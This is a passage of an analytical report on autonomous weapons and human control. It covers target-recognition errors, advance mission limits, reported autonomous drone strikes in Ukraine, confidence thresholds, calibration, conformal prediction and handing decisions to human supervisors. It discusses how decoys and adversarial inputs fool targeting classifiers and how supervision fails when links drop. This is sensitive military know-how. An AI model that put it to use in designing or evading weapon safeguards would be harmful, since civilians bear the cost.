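| Behaviour | A little | She may notice a fault only when the system announces a wrong target or fires at it. |
| Unforeseen situations | A little | She may recognise that something is wrong, but often too late to stop the first shot. |

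A drone that searches a road for hours would rate lower on context and on time and place, because it might attack anywhere along its route and people on the ground move. A swarm would lower all five ratings unless the supervisor could check each attack separately.

A commander can improve the ratings in shared airspace by switching from a veto to prior approval whenever friendly aircraft are due back. This works best when the enemy is inactive. The Truman's jets returned while the strike group still had reports of attack drones in the air, so requiring approval for every shot would have protected the pilots but put the ships at some risk.

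## How much uncertainty can limits set before launch tolerate?

If the commander of the drone over the farm track relies on limits set in advance, she will never see the load of pipe or the people in the yard. Before launch, she has to judge whether she could accept every attack her limits allow.

### What each limit replaces

Each limit spares the commander from having to know something about a particular attack, but only if a forecast holds.

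| Limit | What she no longer needs to know | Forecast it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Target type: rocket launchers only | Which vehicle the drone will attack | Few harmless vehicles on the road look like launchers to its sensors. |
| Area: six kilometres of road instead of sixty | Exactly where it will attack | Nobody lives or works close to where a launcher might stop. |
| Duration: one hour instead of six | Exactly when it will attack | Nothing important changes within the hour. |
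| Number of attacks: one | How often it would repeat a mistake | She could accept the harm from one mistake. |

The limit on target type depends heavily on the sensors. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites. She can also send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. If she adds a camera, she can require all the sensors to agree before an attack. But a moving tank causes little vibration on soft ground, so there she might have to switch off the vibration sensor or the weapon would find nothing. Her choice of sensors therefore also depends on a forecast of the terrain.

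Some targets also stay lawful for longer than others. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, explains that a tank is a military object by nature, but a bridge or a mobile phone tower is a lawful target only while it contributes to the enemy's military action. A bridge could lose that status while the weapon is still searching for it.

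Physical limits are the most dependable because they work even when the forecast is wrong. Wood's examples are a weapon with a single grenade, which cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles, which cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A software boundary is weaker because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may cross it by accident, whereas a drone with fuel for one hour will come down after about an hour wherever it is.

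### A weapon that mistakes school buses for armour

Trumbull imagines a drone that circles over a chosen area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into the vehicle and explodes. In tests it recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for them. The 99 per cent figure measures how well the drone finds real targets, not the risk to people on a bus.

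If the drone meets one bus, the chance that it attacks is 10 per cent. If it meets ten buses before any armour, and its errors are independent, the chance that it leaves all ten alone is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that it attacks one of them is about 65 per cent. For *n* buses, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which gives 41 per cent for five buses and 88 per cent for twenty. The drone can hit only one bus because it destroys itself in the attack.

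If the drone meets an armoured vehicle first, it will almost certainly attack it, and the buses will be safe. The danger therefore depends on how many buses the drone meets before its first real target. A commander who sends it to an area that enemy armour left the day before increases that danger, because the drone will keep searching until it mistakes something for a target or runs out of time.

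Trumbull proposes three ways to reduce the risk.

| Measure | What it reduces | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Flying only at night | Harm, because children are unlikely to be on a bus | The drone still mistakes buses for armour, perhaps more often in the dark, and someone may be on board. |
| Staying at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) from known schools | Encounters, because most school buses park there at night | Some buses park elsewhere, and the commander's map may lack some schools. |
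| Using a smaller munition | Harm to people near a real armoured vehicle | It could still kill the people inside a bus. |

Suppose nine of the ten buses are parked at schools. The exclusion zones then cut the number of encounters from ten to one, and the chance of hitting a bus from 65 to 10 per cent. If one bus in 50 has anyone on board at night, the chance of hitting an occupied bus is 0.2 per cent (0.1 × 0.02). Trumbull concludes that after such measures an operator can be confident that the weapon will not strike civilian objects, even without knowing when or where it will attack.

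That may be reasonable on an ordinary night. But if the town is evacuating its residents by bus, the buses are away from the schools and carrying people, so the exclusion zones and the night-time limit fail together. The chance of hitting an occupied bus rises from 0.2 per cent to 65 per cent, although the drone's software and limits have not changed.

Exclusion zones also depend on the records used to draw them. American records listed the school in Minab as a naval facility, so a commander who relied on them would have had no reason to draw a zone around it.

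### Why risk grows with area and time

In another of Trumbull's examples, a weapon searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks for 24 hours. If it attacks a tank in an open field during fighting, there are probably no civilians nearby, but the same tank might later drive through a town. A square with that area is ten miles across, so a tank moving at 20 miles per hour could cross it in half an hour. A 24-hour mission also includes the times when children travel to and from school, so the commander can't avoid them by flying the weapon only at night.

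Longer missions bring more encounters. If the drone meets two school buses an hour and no armour, the chance that it has attacked a bus is 19 per cent after one hour, 65 per cent after five and more than 99 per cent after 24.

The effect of area depends on how many drones are searching. A single drone flying at constant speed meets about as many vehicles per hour in a large area as in a small one with similar traffic. A larger area is still riskier because the commander's forecast has to cover more places. If she sends enough drones to cover the whole area, doubling the area doubles the encounters, and doubling both the area and the duration roughly quadruples them.

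Forecasts also go out of date. Suppose each hour brings a 2 per cent chance of an event, such as an evacuation, that makes the forecast wrong. The forecast will still be right at the end of a one-hour mission 98 per cent of the time, a six-hour mission 89 per cent of the time (0.98⁶) and a 24-hour mission only 62 per cent of the time. Nobody could measure such a rate accurately in a war, but a commander can be fairly sure it is higher in a town near the front than on the open sea.

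### When every weapon makes the same mistake

The 65 per cent figure assumes that the drone's mistakes about different buses are independent. This is unlikely if the buses are the same model and the light is the same. If ten drones with identical software each meet one bus, then in the extreme case either all of them make the mistake, because of conditions such as low sun, or none do.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
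|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one mistaken attack | 65% | 10% |
| Average number of buses attacked | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the drones attack all ten buses | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Identical errors make a mistake in every case much more likely, even though they lower the chance of at least one mistake. A commander who asked only about the chance of at least one mistake would be reassured but could still lose ten buses.

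An average error rate from testing can hide this problem. If one tenth of the buses in the trial were a long-nosed model, and the software misidentified all of those and none of the others, its measured error rate would be 10 per cent. In a town that uses only the long-nosed model, the drones would attack every bus they met.

### The test near Bakhmut

Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly used ten fully autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without further human input.

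The account comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy was well placed to know about it, but as a drone maker he also has an interest in making autonomous drones look effective.

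The drones had instructions to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Because these instructions put almost no limit on target type, the safety of everyone else depended on the forecast that only enemy soldiers would be there. That forecast may have been good on a heavily contested part of the front. Even so, a rule to attack everything makes no exception for any wounded or surrendering Russian soldiers in the area.

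The later flight could show how many bodies and wrecks there were, but not whether either soldier had his hands up when the drone arrived. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test cannot show how often such drones attack someone they should spare.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from a *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises.

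Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted, and the specialists said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that its software chose the final target. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and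 scattered shrapnel before reaching its target.

These reports and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) all rest on the same investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. Most of the physical evidence came from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. The American reporters did see the wreckage of two other drones and photograph their computers, and Nvidia confirmed that the hardware was its own.

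The missing antenna suggests that nobody could steer the drone at the end of its flight, but it could have been flying to a stored position. The code is better evidence that the software chose the target. Earlier finds also make the account more plausible. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Ukrainian analysis of another Russian drone, the V2U, which also lacked the parts needed for operator control and selected targets independently.

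If the account is right, this drone was narrowly limited to one petrol station and one kind of object. The failure came from its behaviour in flight. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved the three people, and a direct hit on the tanks might have killed more. Limits protect civilians only if the person who sets them chooses them for that purpose, and limiting a drone to a petrol station in a city is a poor way to protect civilians.

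### Can a weapon extend a commander's will?

Wood argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. He separates the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square and sends a weapon that can do so, each attack follows from her decision, which makes the weapon "will-extending".

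He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing. The thrower knows that civilians might be inside. If the grenade kills them, nobody would say that the thrower had no control over it. Similarly, a commander who takes precautions but sends a weapon she knows may mistake a bulldozer for a tank remains responsible if it does.

Wood contrasts such weapons with software that recommends targets, which can lead people to hand over their judgement to a machine even when they formally approve each attack. This fairly challenges the idea that human involvement is always better when it comes later. A commander who spends a day choosing limits for one mission may exercise more judgement than an approver with 43 seconds for each target.

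He requires the people who use the weapon to understand it well enough to foresee what it will probably do, and to act in good faith. He says they should also take more precautions as the distance and time between launch and attack increase. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and Trumbull also treats such learning as an extra source of uncertainty. He adds that his argument does not necessarily favour using autonomous weapons, since other ethical and legal objections may apply.

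Control in this sense mainly establishes who is responsible. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but is using it with gross negligence. If so, a weapon can be under control while its user has no idea whom it will hit. Wood uses this argument to rebut the claim that nobody is responsible for an unsupervised weapon. Its weakness is that a commander cannot use it to decide how large an area is too large.

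Like Horowitz and Scharre's stone from a sling, the grenade is a poor comparison for a weapon that searches for hours. Wood also mentions anti-tank mines, which he considers clearly not inherently immoral. A mine is a better comparison because it waits for its target, but that wait is also dangerous, since a mine buried in a farm track during a war can destroy a tractor years after the last tank has left.

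### Facts that change after launch

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) objects in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that a decision made before launch may not cover what the weapon later does. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Developers train the software to recognize a type of target, but nobody shows it the actual object it will attack.

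Zaporizhzhia is not the best case for this objection because the operators reportedly chose a particular petrol station as well as a category, and anyone could have foreseen that people might be near it. The objection is more convincing when the facts change in a way nobody considered. For example, villagers might flee a burst dam in abandoned army lorries. A commander who permitted attacks on such lorries intended to destroy military vehicles, but the lorries carrying villagers would still match her description.

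Another of Wood's examples helps show where he and his critics differ. He imagines setting his office thermostat in the morning and being unable to change it for the rest of the day. A colleague with a medical condition then visits and may fall ill because the room is too cold. Wood says that he had control of the thermostat and failed in his duty, perhaps because he forgot about the visit. His account works if he knew the colleague was coming, but if the colleague arrives unannounced, Wood has forgotten nothing and still can't warm the room.

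A commander can similarly accept the risk of hitting a bulldozer because she knows about it. She cannot weigh a risk that has never occurred to her, so she can only acknowledge that something unforeseen might happen and set limits tight enough to contain it.

### Failures that nobody can stop

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats control as a question of safety. He says people need to be able to predict what a system will do in its surroundings and correct it when it does something else. Wood's policy loop covers prediction, but when limits are set before launch, nobody can correct the system during the mission, so any error in the prediction directly affects the outcome.

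Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and how long a failure goes uncorrected. If a person must approve attacks beforehand, that person can halt the weapon after its first odd recommendation. A weapon that nobody supervises could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type have the same fault, they could all fail at once.

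Suppose a commander launches 20 drones with four missiles each, and their software mistakes the farm lorries in this district for launchers. The drones could make 80 mistaken attacks before anyone knew. If she launched five drones at a time and inspected the results before sending the next five, they could make at most 20 before the first inspection. Each drone would still operate without supervision, but she would have some supervision over the group. This approach takes longer and sacrifices surprise, and it works only if someone can see what the first drones hit. The piloted drones that reportedly flew over the area near Bakhmut afterwards could have provided that view.

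Better testing reduces the chance of such failures, but Scharre argues that it can never eliminate them from complex systems, because there are too many possible interactions to check. He accepts that the risk may be manageable for very simple weapons in limited, controlled settings. AI has advanced since he wrote, and recognition software now makes fewer mistakes. But this progress has also encouraged armed forces to give weapons harder tasks, and the damage from a fault still grows with the number of weapons that share it.

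### From control to command

Some writers would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that sets out what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulations, they would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow what the system does. The directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for later review.

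Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. She concedes that studies often find no link between these directives and the outcomes that matter, and that patients' conditions change quickly in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. She replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement.

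The reply is only partly convincing. Restricting the functions helps, but a machine that always follows its instructions offers no protection when the facts have changed. Relatives and doctors can interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, but nobody can do this for the instructions of a drone without a link. The planning may be more valuable than the document it produces. If a simulation included an evacuation by bus, the commander might decide to check for an evacuation just before launch, or to wait until it was over.

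*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase differently, basing it on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. In its fictional example, a robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves when the news arrives.

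This is sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient, but it would be dangerous for an armed drone. If the drone could relax its limits whenever its link failed, an enemy could loosen them by jamming the radio, and approval after an attack could not undo any deaths. Hepworth and colleagues do insist on guardrails, but the example shows that a limit on the use of force has to hold when the link fails. A commander might let the drone choose its own route while forbidding it to attack outside the area or after the hour is up.

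### Advance limits and the five kinds of uncertainty

These ratings assume a one-hour mission in a small area with few civilians, a weapon with one munition, and a commander with recent information.

| Kind of uncertainty | How much advance limits can tolerate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A little near objects that resemble the target, much where there are none | Nobody checks the software's label, so the commander has to keep the weapon away from look-alikes. |
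| Context | A little | She can avoid places where people usually gather, but nobody can respond if someone arrives. |
| Time and place | Much | She need not know exactly when or where the attack will happen if she could accept it anywhere within the limits. |
| Behaviour | A little | Nobody can correct a fault, though carrying one munition restricts the damage. |
| Unforeseen situations | Almost none | The weapon carries on unless its designers happened to include a rule that stops it. |

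The drone's original mission, six hours over sixty kilometres of road, would rate much lower on time and place. Somewhere along that road there is probably a yard, a market or a school where the commander would not accept an attack. A weapon that hunts submarines far from shipping lanes could search for longer, because few civilians are there and little resembles a submarine. In 2016, Scharre thought armed forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully undersea if they restricted the weapons enough in space and time.

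## Can a machine recognise a situation it does not understand and ask for help?

Designers could program a weapon to attack only when its software is confident, and otherwise to hold fire, withdraw or call a human. The drone over the farm track would then on its own attack a launcher in plain view, but call the supervisor about the shape under the tarpaulin. This saves her attention for cases where she might change the outcome, but it works only if the software's confidence drops when the software is likely to be wrong.

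### How sure is sure enough?

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits the basic rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, which showed how to set a confidence threshold once abstaining has a known cost. Suppose the probability that an object is a real target is *p*, a wrong attack costs *W*, and holding fire on a real target costs *H*. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because it goes wrong only if the object is not a target. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pH*. Attacking is at least as good as holding fire when (1 − *p*)*W* ≤ *pH*, which rearranges to

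*p* ≥ *W* / (*W* + *H*).

As with unidentified tracks in air defence, the threshold depends only on how much worse a wrong attack is than a lost target. It is 90 per cent (9/10) if a wrong attack is 9 times as bad, 99 per cent if it is 99 times as bad, and 99.9 per cent if it is 999 times as bad.

The drone's third option is to ask a human supervisor. Suppose she always finds the right answer, and let *A* be the combined loss from taking up her attention and from targets that escape while the drone waits. Asking is better than attacking if *A* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, and better than holding fire if *A* is less than *pH*. The table uses *W* = 99 and *H* = 1.

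| Cost of asking | Hold fire | Ask | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 10% | 10% to 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 0.5 | below 50% | 50% to 99.5% | above 99.5% |
| 0.99 or more | below 99% | never | 99% or above |

The drone should therefore meet a higher standard before attacking without consulting its supervisor when she is reliable and has time to spare. If she is busy, it should hold fire more often, but it should still never attack below 99 per cent.

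In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) varied the penalty for an error from half to 20 times the penalty for deferring. The best policy was to act on every prediction when the error penalty was lowest and to defer often when it was highest. Their method cannot estimate these penalties, so they leave the choice to whoever uses the robot.

For a weapon, this means deciding how many escaped launchers would be as bad as one attack on farm workers. The answer depends partly on the war, since letting a launcher escape is worse if it is about to fire on a town than if it has broken down. It also depends on how much risk to civilians is acceptable, which cannot be determined from training images. A commander has to make that judgement and answer for it. An engineer who sets the threshold at 90 per cent because it worked well in a trial has in effect decided, perhaps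 without realising it, that a wrong attack is only nine times as bad as a lost target.

Even a well-chosen threshold accounts only for what *p* measures. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, a real launcher will pass the threshold even if a family is sheltering behind it.

### What a confidence score is worth

The threshold also depends on the software being well calibrated, which means that its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 99 of every 100 cases where it reports 99 per cent. Suppose the drone's software reports 99 per cent but is right only 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such attacks, the commander would expect 10 mistakes and get 100. If a mistaken attack does 99 times as much harm as missing a valid target, those mistakes would do 9,900 units of harm, while holding fire every time would have done 900. Attacking at the threshold was supposed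 to do no more harm than holding fire, but it would do 11 times as much.

Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, according to *MUSE* (2026), which tested one on sensing with short radio waves. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Designers choose that number using labelled examples that the network did not train on. With two possible labels, dividing by 2.1 turns a reported 99 per cent into 90 per cent, and 90 per cent into 74 per cent. In *MUSE*, temperature scaling reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 45 to 70 per cent across four datasets. With two labels, it does not change the order of the scores, so a load of pipe that scored higher than a real launcher before scaling will still score higher afterwards.

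Besides being well calibrated, the software's confidence scores have to be lower for the cases it gets wrong. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, software that gave every vehicle a 1 per cent chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the launchers.

Gaus and colleagues tested whether confidence predicts errors in software that recognises what a person is doing, using three civilian datasets. Confidence became a dependable guide to errors only once the software reached a minimum accuracy, which ranged from about 33 to 70 per cent across the datasets. On one dataset, acting only on the most confident tenth of predictions cut the error rate from 36.5 to 19.9 per cent, which would still be much too high for a weapon. Switching between two ways of measuring uncertainty changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the choice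 of confidence threshold mattered far more.

### Objects the software has never seen

A classifier trained on launchers, tanks and lorries has to divide its confidence among those three labels even when the camera points at a combine harvester. It may give "launcher" 97 per cent only because the harvester looks even less like a tank or a lorry. Designers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training examples.

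Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, evaluated such checks on radar images of ships. They trained classifiers on two types of ship and then tested them on a third type. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Each figure is for the best of six models. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

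| Dataset | Unfamiliar type | Score based on low confidence | Score based on distance from known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 63% | 60% |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42% | 66% |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46% | 58% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75% | 83% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58% | 48% |

Distance usually worked better, but it did worse than guessing for tankers in the second dataset. The figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a commander could not pick the best model for an unfamiliar ship without knowing in advance what kind it would be. Gaus and colleagues found a similar weakness. On one dataset, their software gave higher average confidence scores to activities that were not in its training data (74 per cent) than to those that were (66 per cent), probably because the new activities resembled known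 ones.

*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a radar system that identifies targets under jamming. The system did better on the same measure, scoring 90.5 per cent with unknown targets, but the jamming conditions matched those in the paper's other experiments. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, still lists detecting unfamiliar targets among the tasks for future research.

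### Sets of labels and learned handovers

Conformal prediction lets software give every plausible label for an image instead of only one. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tested it on drone footage of events such as fires and floods. Designers set aside some labelled images for calibration and calculate a score for each. In the simplest version, the score is one minus the probability that the software gave to the true label. They then find a cut-off that about 90 per cent of the scores do not exceed. With 99 calibration images, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

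If that score is 0.8, the software lists every label to which it gives a probability of at least 0.2. For a vehicle rated 55 per cent launcher, 40 per cent lorry and 5 per cent tractor, it lists "launcher" and "lorry", so the drone holds fire or calls the supervisor. The drone attacks only if "launcher" is the sole label.

The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90 per cent of sets contain the true label. This average covers everything the drone examines, not just the vehicles it attacks. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them launchers, and 99 per cent of the sets contain the true label. The other 100 sets could all belong to lorries that the software labelled only "launcher". If the software also labelled all 100 real launchers correctly, half the drone's attacks would hit lorries. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) similarly warns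 that the guarantee does not hold for each class separately.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration data. The two must be "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee may not hold in snow, in an unfamiliar district or with a different mix of traffic.

Learning to defer also takes the human's abilities into account. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most such systems use labelled cases and past human decisions to learn when to rely on the software and when to pass a case to a person. This could prevent pointless requests for help. If the software is right about vehicles under tarpaulins 70 per cent of the time, and the supervisor is right 65 per cent of the time with the same video, asking her will not help. With a 99 per cent threshold, the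 drone should hold fire unless one of them can get a better view.

A rule learned from a rested supervisor's recorded decisions may fail when she is tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes tracking how much work she has done and limiting how often the software calls her. To train such a rule for a weapon, an armed force would need records of its crews' decisions and reliable evidence of what each target was.

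### When conditions change

Recent tests on overhead and military images show that recognition can depend heavily on familiar conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) trained a network on radar images of civilian cars, buses and trucks. The network identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in the kinds of scene it had trained on, but only 22.8 per cent in new ones, partly because it had learned the backgrounds. In a test using familiar scenes, a network that saw only the background still picked the correct vehicle type from 40 options 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

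Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a general-purpose image model on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81 and 88 per cent correctly in two of them but only 45 per cent in the third. The model had not been trained for the task, so a specialised one would probably do better. But a commander who had checked this model only on the two easier videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

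A fall in accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence fell with it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in 16 image models given overhead pictures. On two datasets, confidence and accuracy differed by only about 2 percentage points on clear images. Under simulated cloud, the gap grew to 44 points for models trained on satellite or aerial images and 25 points for models trained on ordinary photographs. Across the classification datasets, accuracy under the heaviest cloud fell to 15 per cent, yet a rule meant to defer doubtful cases deferred almost none.

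Neither temperature scaling nor combining several models could make up for the damage. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The models had not been adapted to cloudy images. Doing so might have helped, but a commander cannot count on designers having prepared for every condition.

Confidence is more reliable in some cases. In one of Gaus and colleagues' tests, removing half the frames from each video barely changed how well uncertainty tracked errors. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) improved the calibration of vehicle sensors' confidence by adjusting it according to how common an object's features were. This method beat standard corrections in both familiar and changed conditions.

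The results for conformal prediction also depend on how much changes. In each test below, the target was for 90 per cent of prediction sets to contain the true label.

| Test | Sets that contained the true label |
|---|---|
| Radio sensing (*MUSE*) | 89% |
| Satellite images from five world regions, using a method designed for regional differences | 88.6% |
| Kidney disease predictions for patients from a different database | 21% to 25% |

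In the satellite result, from *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026), a typical set contained about seven of 62 possible labels. An analyst might find such a set useful, but a weapon would have to hold fire. The kidney result, from *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), is medical, but it shows how completely the guarantee can fail when the data changes.

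Other methods can cope when only the mix of cases changes. The method in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) met its target across different mixtures of 26 kinds of data, where the standard method sometimes failed. For new conditions, designers can collect new labelled examples and recalibrate. In a war, they would have to find out what the vehicles in the new district were, which may be difficult during the fighting.

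Showing that a threshold works in new conditions also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone is right at least 99 per cent of the time when it decides to attack, testers would need 299 independent cases without a mistake (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). Hundreds of video frames of one lorry would not count, because they are not independent.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested thresholds for accepting or rejecting car detections from laser sensors. They chose the thresholds in clear weather or at short range, then applied them in rain or at long range. When they treated every frame as independent, some thresholds let through more false detections than the target limit allowed, and those that met the limit rejected most of the correct detections. When they instead treated each recording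 as a single independent sample, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show that any target limit had been met.

### Why an enemy is harder than bad weather

Testers can estimate how often rain makes the software fail by recording images on rainy days, because rain does not target the software's weaknesses. But an enemy can look for mistakes the software makes with high confidence, then cause them again. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats an attack as a worst-case change in conditions.

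Suppose the drone's software is well calibrated on ordinary traffic, so that 99 of 100 vehicles it labels "launcher" with 99 per cent confidence are launchers. If the enemy adds 50 decoys that get the same score, only 99 of the 150 vehicles, or 66 per cent, will be launchers. The same software will now overstate the chance that a vehicle is a launcher. Striking a decoy in an empty field might only waste a munition, but striking one beside a house could kill people.

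*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that, under attack, the share of conformal sets that contain the true label can fall arbitrarily far below the guaranteed level. An attacker can also increase the system's uncertainty. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that some attacks leave the true label in the set but add many others. A weapon that holds fire when uncertain would then fail to fire on real targets, and one that calls a human would flood the supervisor with requests. Calibrating on examples of attacks can help, but designers have to guess which attacks the enemy will try.

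There is little public evidence of how well this works in battle. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) argues that military deception should now target automated sensing and classification as well as commanders. Maurin served in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, so he has relevant experience and a commercial interest. He says the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he has observed. He also expects software trained on confirmed examples to recognise known decoys, so any advantage from them may not last.

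### Handing over in time

When the software does detect uncertainty, the supervisor has to be able to take over. *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains that the driver of an automated car has to regain situation awareness, understand the takeover request and take the controls again. A review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), defines takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input. This measure would be too generous for a weapon, because the supervisor may touch the controls long before she understands what is in the farmyard.

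Suppose an operator needs five seconds to notice the drone's request, 20 to understand the scene and 20 to check another source. A drone that can circle for ten minutes can wait those 45 seconds. A defensive weapon facing a missile that will arrive in 15 seconds cannot wait that long, so its request would only interrupt her. The drone should send its request as soon as it detects a vehicle it cannot assess with confidence, before it begins an attack, and the request should specify what is uncertain.

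A car can slow down while its driver takes over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the same idea to an autonomous vessel, which makes a cautious manoeuvre while it waits for a human to respond to its alert. The study of how operators handled this covered only five sessions, too few to show how often a handover succeeds. A drone could likewise climb away or circle without attacking, though this uses fuel and may expose it to enemy fire.

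If a supervisor receives too many requests for help, a drone can run out of time to wait for an answer. If each request takes her two minutes on average, she can answer at most 30 an hour. In a standard queueing model with requests arriving at random, the average wait before she reaches a request would be two minutes at 15 requests an hour and 18 minutes at 27. Snow that confused several drones at once would make the queue longer.

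*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this by making the penalty for asking depend on how busy the experts are. A long queue should mostly make a weapon with a 99 per cent threshold hold fire more often. If its designer let the drone attack any target whose request went unanswered, that would replace prior approval with a veto when the supervisor was least able to use it.

### When nobody answers

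*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may have to act with its communications cut and faster than a commander can intervene. Its designers therefore have to choose what it does when a request for help gets no answer. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), under the US directive a weapon that cannot carry out an engagement as its operator intended should seek further human input or end the engagement.

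If a request for help gets no answer, the safest default for the drone over the farm track is usually to hold fire and fly home. But the commander of a ship under missile attack on an empty sea might reasonably let the defensive system fire.

Defaults also matter in simulation. When Gaus and colleagues replaced a robot's default instruction to wait safely with one to carry on straight ahead, collisions rose substantially, whichever measure of uncertainty the robot used.

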